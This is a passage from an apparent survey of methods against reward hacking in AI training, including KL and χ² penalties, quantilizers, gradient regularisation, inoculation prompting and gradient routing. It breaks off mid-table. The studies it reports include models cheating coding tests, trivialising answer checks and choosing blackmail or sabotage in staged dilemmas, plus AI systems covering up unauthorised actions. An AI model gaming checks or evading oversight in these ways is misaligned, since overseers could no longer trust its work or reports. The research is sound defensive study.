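Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a strict KL penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Their proof uses a policy that nearly always copies the reference policy but, with probability c/t, gives an answer whose error is greater than t. This raises the average proxy score by at least about c, however large t is. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (c/t) × log((c/t)/p), where p is the reference policy's chance of an error greater than t.

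The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where p = 1/t³, with a light one, where p = e^−t:

| Size of error, t | How often the policy uses such answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no divergence from the reference by exploiting more extreme errors less often. It behaves like the reference the rest of the time, so true value hardly changes. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation brings no benefit, not that it causes a disaster.

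If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points.

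Light tails alone don't explain why the true scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments still fell as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on true value. For example, suppose true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers worth between −1 and 1, to which it adds a lot of noise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers that the noise happened to raise, so harder optimisation can't find the answers worth 3 or 4.

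The theorem proves only that bad policies exist. Training that learns from samples may never sample a one-in-a-billion answer, in which case limited search, not the KL penalty, protects the system. Capping the reward also prevents this failure, but it can cause another error if real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

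A KL penalty can also fail because of its reference policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference policy that predicts what a trusted person would do. An uncertain predictor must assign some probability to actions the person would never take, and an agent can exploit that uncertainty. They prove that the penalty then becomes unreliable for advanced agents, although they say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure.

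### Penalising unfamiliar situations

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes to each action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can choose actions close to the reference policy's while patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compares policies by their *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

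The paper also replaces KL divergence with χ² divergence. χ² divergence takes the number of times more common each state and action has become, averages it over what the trained policy does, and subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it penalises rare behaviour much less. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 and the χ² divergence is about 100,000.

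The new objective is the proxy reward minus λ√χ², and it comes with a guarantee if the policy avoids situations that the base policy never reaches. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure changes in both in standard deviations. The gain in true reward is then at least

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.19 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 4, the bound is negative, so the same proxy gain might come with a fall in true reward.

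The paper tested the penalty in five environments. These are the median true rewards with the best strength for each penalty (traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
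| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the χ² penalty did better in every column, though only slightly for the chatbot. But in the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty achieved little of the possible improvement. In the gridworld, it beat training on the true reward, so training on the true reward must not have found the best policy. Choosing the best penalty strength also requires some measure of the true reward, which developers usually lack.

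Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case results than the method in *Correlated Proxies*. But the correlation doesn't constrain the reward in states the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. Training therefore gives the policy no incentive to explore those states, even if the best behaviour is there.

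### Stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate when to stop optimising the proxy from the geometry of the problem.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. These points form a convex shape with flat faces. Expected reward rises steadily in one direction through this shape, but the directions for proxy and true reward usually differ by an angle θ. Steepest ascent on the proxy follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then continues along that face. If θ is below 90°, both rewards rise at first, but after the turn at a face, true reward can fall. Because the shape is convex, the proxy has no local optimum below its maximum, so this theory explains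 overoptimisation but not getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

Suppose θ is 30° and each reward rises by 1 per unit of distance in its own direction. On a flat surface, the true reward's direction could lie on either side of the proxy's:

| Angle between path and proxy direction | Proxy gain per unit | True gain, worse side | True gain, better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
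| 40° | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

True reward can fall once the proxy gain per unit drops below sin θ, which is 0.5 here. The rule is to stop at that point, before the path in the last row. If the true reward is on the better side, stopping gives up a gain of 0.77 per unit. A developer who wrongly believed that θ was at most 15° would use a threshold of 0.26 and continue, possibly reducing the true reward.

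To use the rule, developers need an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and a true reward that they can't write down. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from the amount of training data or from a sample of expensive expert judgements. Training stops sooner than necessary if the estimate is too high, but an estimate that is too low can lead to a result as bad as having no rule.

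In tests on small simulated environments with many pairs of proxy and true rewards, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule. With a correct θ, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as those a person might take, by their proxy score. Instead of searching for the best one, it picks at random from the top fraction q, with each action keeping its relative probability.

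If the trusted distribution chooses an action with probability p, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability 100p if it is in the top 1%, and never otherwise. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so expected harm is at most 100 times (in general, 1/q times) that of the trusted distribution. Suppose one in a million of a trusted person's decisions causes £1 million of damage, an average of £1 per decision. The quantilizer would average at most £100 per decision, whereas a maximiser that ranked the damaging action first would cause £1 million every time.

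The price is a lower proxy score. If scores in the trusted distribution follow a normal curve, the averages are as follows:

| q | Limit on expected harm | Average score above the trusted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 × | 1.75 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 100 × | 2.67 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 1,000 × | 3.37 standard deviations |

Each tenfold increase in the permitted harm yields a smaller gain than the last. The quantilizer also never does anything that the trusted distribution excludes, however good it would be. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely, but this offers little protection when n is 60,000.

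The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.01, a particular ten-step sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 100, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the proxy. A quantilizer gives the best guaranteed performance when the proxy can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only to a limited extent. If only the overrating is limited, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee.

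Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using human play as the trusted distribution. The quantilizers beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in a game where a one-legged robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

Random choice might also help against wireheading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) argues that tampering may need a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, so an agent that picks at random among well-rewarded policies would often avoid it. The paper's guarantee can be weak, though, when the agent must spend much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

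### Flat regions

A different approach lets the policy move far from its starting point but keeps it where the proxy is likely to be accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) does this by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective. This *gradient regularisation* favours flat peaks, where small changes to the parameters barely change the score.

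Suppose a language model that grades maths answers scores a wrong answer 1 out of 5, but scores the same answer 5 when it has extra brackets around it. The brackets don't make the answer better, so most of the difference must be error. A peak in the proxy's score that depends on exact formatting is sharp, because small changes to the policy lose the high score. At a flat peak, similar answers get similar scores, which leaves less room for this kind of error. Gradient regularisation should therefore make optimisation less likely to end at a sharp peak.

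Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for continuous actions, such as steering angles, on the assumption that similar actions have similar true rewards. Text fits that assumption less well, because changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. But their experiments with language models support the method. The table gives the accuracy of two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, after training with either an exact check of the answer or a language model as judge:

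| | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model learned to fool the judge and almost stopped solving problems. The KL penalty prevented this but limited the smaller model's performance when answers were checked exactly. On general instructions, where a reward model supplied the score, a 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

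Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could also favour a flat peak where the proxy is wrong, though they had not seen this happen. A plateau where training has stalled is also flat, so we can't tell from flatness whether a better behaviour exists elsewhere.

### Trusted directions

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study the direction in which training changes a model's parameters. For each weight matrix, they break the total change since the start of training into components and rank them by size. They then compare the direction of the largest component at step 20 with its direction at step 80, where a similarity of 1 means no change. The average similarity was around 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it.

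*Trusted-direction projection* starts with a short period of supervised training on clean data and records the 1, 5 or 10 directions in which this training changes the network most. During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of each gradient that lies outside these directions. The idea is that learning to solve problems and learning to exploit a loophole change the network in different directions.

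They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model, using maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. True reward, measured without the loophole, changed as follows:

| Method | Peak | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
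| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection raised the peak only slightly, so most of its benefit came from preventing the later collapse. Stopping ordinary training at exactly the right moment would have given 0.505, but the proxy score was still rising then.

Gradient regularisation worked well in Ackermann and colleagues' tests but failed here, perhaps because a loophole in the prompt works however the model words its answer. The exploit would then be a broad, flat peak, the case Ackermann and colleagues had warned about.

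Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers only one model and one kind of loophole. A change of direction isn't always a bad sign, since a model that finds a better way to solve problems might also need to move in a new direction. Restricting the directions can also create local optima, as in Bhandari and Russo's example of the single-parameter agent, where the policies leading to the best one were unavailable.

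### A good or bad place to stay

All these methods rely on something developers already trust, such as a reference policy, human demonstrations or an estimate of the proxy's error. The methods that keep a policy close to its starting point work well only if that point is good or near something good. If the policy starts at a poor local optimum, these methods help keep it there.

The coding model that had nearly settled on a shortcut shows how strong this effect can be. It starts out writing a working program only 1% of the time. The proxy is right to score that action highest, so there is no error for a KL penalty to guard against. Even with perfect optimisation, though, the best policy under the penalty writes a working program only this often:

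| β | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 2.2% | 36% | 97% |

Lowering β would let the model move away from the shortcut. But if an exploit started out as rare as the improvement and earned the same reward, its probability would rise just as much. The penalty depends on how rare an action was at the start, not on its true value, so it can't hold back exploits without also holding back equally rare improvements.

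One way to reduce this trade-off is to restrict only some kinds of change. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty to preserve a chosen persona, the character a model adopts in a given context. The method requires a persona worth preserving, but in the paper's reinforcement learning tests it cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% while keeping the gains in accuracy.

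Another way is to periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that the model can move further from where it started without a large penalty at any stage. Ackermann and colleagues also tested these *reference resets*. On a summarisation task, resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but barely changed another's, which went from 82.5% to 82.0%. If training reaches the best policy at every stage, ten stages give the same result as a single penalty a tenth as strong. In the coding example, that would raise the share of working programs from 2.2% to 97%, or let an equally rewarded exploit spread just as far.

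## Moving a trained system off a bad local optimum

To move a trained system off a poor behaviour, developers can change the proxy so that the behaviour is no longer a peak, change what the model learns from each rewarded attempt, or start training from a point that leads to a better peak.

### Repairing the proxy

In Island Navigation, where models learned to drown because wandering lost more points, designers could remove the incentive to drown by subtracting another 50 points for entering the water. A quick drowning would then score −52 and wandering for all 50 moves would score −50, so exploring would score better even if it rarely succeeded. The designers wouldn't need to change the network or the training method, but they would first have to notice that the models drown.

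Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse repeated corrections in their model of omitted attributes. At regular intervals, a person looks at what the system has done and gives it a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. Without further assumptions, switching the system off immediately gives the best guaranteed result, because the system might otherwise ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only when this frees resources for measured ones.

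The person builds each proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity (true value added per unit of resources), so the proxy is a good guide near the current state. The faster the system changes the world, the more often the person must check it to keep it within that region. The system also must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

Their recommendation service, where maximising a fixed proxy of revenue plus engagement did harm, shows how far this gets. Sensitivity in this example is 1 divided by twice an attribute's level, so the scarcest attributes matter most. At the start those are revenue and engagement, and the same proxy is a good choice for a while. Suppose the service first uses its spare resources and then takes more from diversity:

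| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.48 |
| Three attributes equal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 6 | 19.86 |

In the last row, three attributes are equally sensitive, but the proxy can include only two. Whichever two the person picks, the service might raise them by cutting the third, which would lower the total. The guarantee therefore ends here, with the total slightly below its maximum of 20.

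A second scheme gets past this point. The system must leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged, and each new proxy contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. Trading wellbeing for revenue brings both to 5.35 and the total to 19.95. Two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this scheme always converges to the best state, but they acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

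The proof also assumes a form of diminishing returns that rules out inferior peaks in true value. If true value had several peaks, a person who approved only small improvements would lead the system up the nearest one. Updating the proxy prevents overoptimisation in this model, but it can't move a system off a poor peak of true value.

### What repairs require from the people who judge

Developers can't calculate sensitivities for a language model, so they read its attempts, look for reward hacks and repair the reward or the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the ideal case, in which the repair closes every loophole. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating in almost every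 attempt by the end of training and had also become more misaligned in unrelated situations. Training on a version without the loopholes avoided the increase in misalignment. But Jose and Stastny knew where the loopholes were because they had built them.

Ordinary developers have to recognise a bad result that their own reward scores highly, so they need information that the reward leaves out. They also need to know what good behaviour would look like. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe encountering this problem at Anthropic when selecting examples of good conduct for training. Using the model that scored answers for RLHF to select the examples worked even worse than checking only that the AI hadn't misbehaved. They think the scoring model had a poor idea of appropriate behaviour in those situations.

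The judges' standards must also stay outside the system's control, unlike the standards of the altered people in the happiness example. Repairing a reward changes only the behaviour it scores, so fixing the coding assistant's grader did not correct its reports, which were ungraded.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the faulty reward but changes the training prompt to request or permit the unwanted behaviour. Developers remove this wording before people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of telling a model to write code that works only on the supplied test case. They hypothesise that the model then doesn't learn to behave this way without being asked.

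The softmax rule suggests one reason why a model learns less from examples of a hack when it trains on them with an inoculation prompt. Training on an example of an answer raises that answer's logit in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the answer's current probability. If a hack has a probability of 1% under the normal prompt and 90% under the inoculation prompt, 1 − π falls from 0.99 to 0.1. This fits the advice of Wichers and colleagues to try several prompts before training and choose the one that best elicits the unwanted behaviour.

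They studied only supervised training on fixed examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with a system prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. According to Jose and Stastny, the models still learned to hack but didn't become misaligned more broadly, and the prompt worked more reliably than the other remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

Jose and Stastny got the same result in their own environment, with five runs for each condition. One of their prompts told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They measured misalignment with eight scores from automated audits and two staged temptations, one to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher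 is worse. Inoculated models cheated too, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

The search therefore still reaches the bad local optimum, and the benefit appears only when the prompt changes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the training prompt included a sentence pointing to it, but almost never did so after the researchers removed that sentence.

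Other results are less encouraging. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which reviews several variants, cites evidence that the method protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites work that attributes some of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever the prompt says.

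The unwanted behaviour also remains in the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. The models seemed well behaved with no system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. So did prompts about writing code, even one that told the model it wrote secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that several common remedies can hide misalignment behind such triggers. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts might never find a trigger that a user could supply by accident.

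*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tries to avoid these triggers by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers remove before release. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research proposes giving the model a relatively safe motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. Faulty rewards might then strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one, and developers could try to neutralise it when the model is in use.

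### Keeping the bad lesson in removable parameters

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can leave undetected ones in place. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead use the monitor to decide which parameters learn from each attempt. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Developers freeze a trained model and add two adapters to every layer, called "retain" and "forget".
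2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on, and the monitor flags the hacks it recognises.
3. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Any other attempt updates both adapters.
4. The model also practises with the retain adapter alone, usually in a separate *anchor environment* where it can't cheat.
5. After training, developers delete the forget adapter.

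The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its answer and the code that checks it, and earns full reward if the two agree. So it can cheat by making the check trivial, dropping one of the rules or changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

With both adapters on, the model used the trivial check in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning, as good a result as any other method achieved. In a control model, training updated both adapters on every attempt, and the model still cheated about 22% of the time after one was deleted. Deleting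 parameters therefore isn't enough unless training has first put the bad behaviour in them.

The other two kinds of cheating never became common during training, perhaps because the model could already earn full reward with a trivial check and had little to gain from the alternatives. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. If this explanation is right, GRAFT benefits from the bad local optimum, because it keeps the model at a hack that the monitor can detect. GRAFT then removes the parameters responsible, a large change that doesn't have to increase reward. If developers resumed ordinary training on the same reward, the model would again be rewarded for cheating.

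Preempting exploration can't be the whole explanation. In some of the six toy environments, a much smaller model kept trying undetectable hacks throughout training, yet it still hacked less with GRAFT than with any other method tested. The forget adapter may act like an inoculation prompt, making hacks so likely that the retain adapter learns little from them. Or it may already contain features related to hacking and so absorb most of each update. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for either mechanism.

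They also tried a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using records of AI agents at work on coding tasks. Half the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the trained models 99 new tasks and told them to cheat:

| Training | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Honest records only | about 30% |
| Both adapters on all records, one deleted | about 80% |
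| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also solved as many tasks as the model trained only on honest records. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%, and the control in the third row solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. It isn't always desirable for a model to refuse when asked to cheat, since a security tester might have a good reason to ask.

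GRAFT can fail if the model cheats in every attempt, because training then has no good attempts to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and disappear when developers delete it. If the adapter learns something too specific to the detected hacks, deleting it won't remove undetected ones. Developers may struggle to find an anchor environment without loopholes, and omitting the anchor step brought performance on the intended task close to zero in two of the six toy environments. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, so it isn't clear how GRAFT would work with the language model monitors developers might use.

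### Starting from a better place

A search can reach a different peak if it starts somewhere else, even with the same proxy and step size. In the ten-option row, moving the start from option 3 to option 4 changes where the search ends from option 2 to option 6. For a language model, the starting point includes what it has learned about how an AI system behaves.

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so on autonomous tasks the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. The models misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

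They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
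| An AI advises users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set resembled the test least, yet it matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Its quality depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

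The mechanism behind inoculation may also work in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on good answers helped more when a ruthless system prompt came before them. A good answer is less likely after such a prompt, so the model has more to learn from it.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks meant to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it. A better starting point helps less if training still rewards the model for moving towards a hack.

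In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour on other subjects, and training without health or science examples still improved answers about health.

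The gains were also harder to undo. Prompts that pushed the model towards harmful behaviour had less effect, while prompts for helpful health answers worked as well as before. Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models to give bad medical advice, and the one with the beneficial traits kept much more of its good behaviour on other subjects. But the other model had been through no reinforcement learning, so the traits may not explain the whole difference. Persistence is useful only if developers chose the right traits, because a model that resists change could be harder to correct.

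Other evidence is less favourable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had been using Kutasov and colleagues' methods in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey describes recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up unauthorised actions. The methods may still have reduced such behaviour, but good test results haven't ruled it out.

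Changing the starting point can make misalignment worse. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix faults. They hoped that learning to cheat would do less damage to the rest of the model's behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and held to that view when challenged. But it learned to cheat faster and ended with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, higher than those of any cheating model trained without the documents.

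They suggest that the documents strengthened a link between cheating and misalignment that was already in the model. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views, later training spread those views as intended. The documents in *Teaching Claude Why* may have worked better because they built on a character that Claude already had, and because later training rewarded the same behaviour. Developers therefore have to judge a new starting point by where further training leads as well as by the model's answers at that point.

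### Wider search needs a better proxy

In the ten-option row, longer jumps freed the search from option 2 but took it on to option 9. Suppose developers can also repair the proxy at an option by setting its score to its true value. A search from option 0 then gives these results, depending on the repairs and on how far it can jump:

| Repairs | Steps of one place | Jumps of up to four places |
|---|---|---|
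| None | Option 2, true value 1 | Option 9, true value 0 |
| Option 9 | Option 2, true value 1 | Option 8, true value 3 |
| Options 8 and 9 | Option 2, true value 1 | Option 6, true value 8 |

Repairs alone don't help, because the search never gets far enough to benefit from them. If the search can also make longer jumps, it reaches the best option, but only after the developers have repaired every bad option that scores higher. If they repair only option 9, the search moves to the next bad option.

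More samples, larger networks, entropy bonuses and exploration prompts all widen the search without improving the proxy, so they suit Island Navigation but not Absent Supervisor.

Developers can sometimes make the repairs afterwards. If the wide search has already reached option 9, repairing options 8 and 9 sends the search back to option 6. Repairing afterwards fails if the search has changed the people who would make the repairs, or has given the system control over its own reward.

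AI systems can also search for better training methods, which makes the same trade-off more important. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly proposed and tested training methods to raise scores on safety benchmarks. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Because the benchmarks are also proxies, Chen and colleagues checked the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. The improvements carried over. They chose these failures partly because people can measure them. Where only fallible human judgement can decide whether a fix works, an equally strong search might find methods that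 merely look successful to the judges.

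## Whether the structure of human values makes the problem general

Each stall described so far has its own cause, such as a reward that makes drowning score better than wandering. A more ambitious argument would make stalling the normal result of alignment by optimisation, because of the structure of human values:

1. Human values have many parts, which interact.
2. True value therefore has many peaks among the possible states of the world, and most of them are poor.
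3. Training is a local search.
4. At a poor peak, feedback doesn't reveal the better ones.
5. Alignment by optimisation will therefore usually stall at a poor peak.

LaCroix came close to this argument when he concluded that any sufficiently complex set of actions contains local optima that may be badly misaligned. But the argument has two gaps, since values can be complex without having many peaks, and a state of the world that is a local peak in value isn't necessarily a local optimum in training.

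### Complexity and interaction

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia-style entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that no short description of a goal would make an AI do the right things unless the AI could keep learning from people. It uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. In everyday life these often go together. A little more freedom may make someone happier, so a weak happiness optimiser might provide it. A powerful one could produce more happiness by creating many brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom.

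Yudkowsky also imagines people trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulation. The people reject each proposal for a reason they hadn't needed to mention before. He contrasts this with learning facts, where a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, apply to many problems. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and notice plots against them, and the same abilities later let them work out general relativity. He doesn't expect learning about values to generalise in this way, so an AI that handles several kinds of moral problem well may fail on the next kind.

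The entry also makes a counting argument, but it shows little about how far human values could be simplified. Suppose a full description of some human value takes 1,000 bytes. Only about 1 in 10²⁴ of all possible strings of that length can be compressed by even 10 bytes, because 10 bytes is 80 bits and 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. That fraction is a poor guide to human values because evolution, upbringing and culture produced them, and such processes leave patterns that a random string would lack.

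A score for even very complex values may have only one peak. If 1,000 features contribute independently and arbitrarily to the score, describing it takes 2,000 numbers, yet a search can reach the single peak by improving one feature at a time. A score that gives 1 to every binary string with an even number of 1s, and 0 to the rest, takes one line to describe, but half of all strings are peaks. In the NK model, a longer list of values raises N, but extra peaks require interactions that make the same change helpful in some combinations and harmful in others.

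Yudkowsky's further claim that value is *fragile* does imply that its components interact. An AI that had learned 950 of the 1,000 bytes might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example because it had missed that a conscious person must experience the happiness. Value then behaves more like a product than a sum. If 20 components each range from 0 to 1, setting one to 0 and the rest to 1 gives 95% of the maximum sum but a product of 0.

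If the value of a future is the product of several components, improving any one of them raises the total as long as all are above zero. If two are at zero, restoring only one changes nothing, so a search can get stuck on this plateau. If restoring either one also has a drawback, the state becomes a local peak. For example, in a future with neither consciousness nor variety, adding variety alone would benefit nobody, and adding consciousness alone would create people who relive one moment forever. This gives the general argument some support, but only for futures that have already lost at least two essentials.

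### Justice as a rugged landscape

Political institutions are a better example of interaction. The political philosopher Gaus (2018) restates the argument of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* with a society that must organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each one to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. He imagines a view of justice that arranges five of them by similarity, with its ideal at the end:

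| Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 (present society) |
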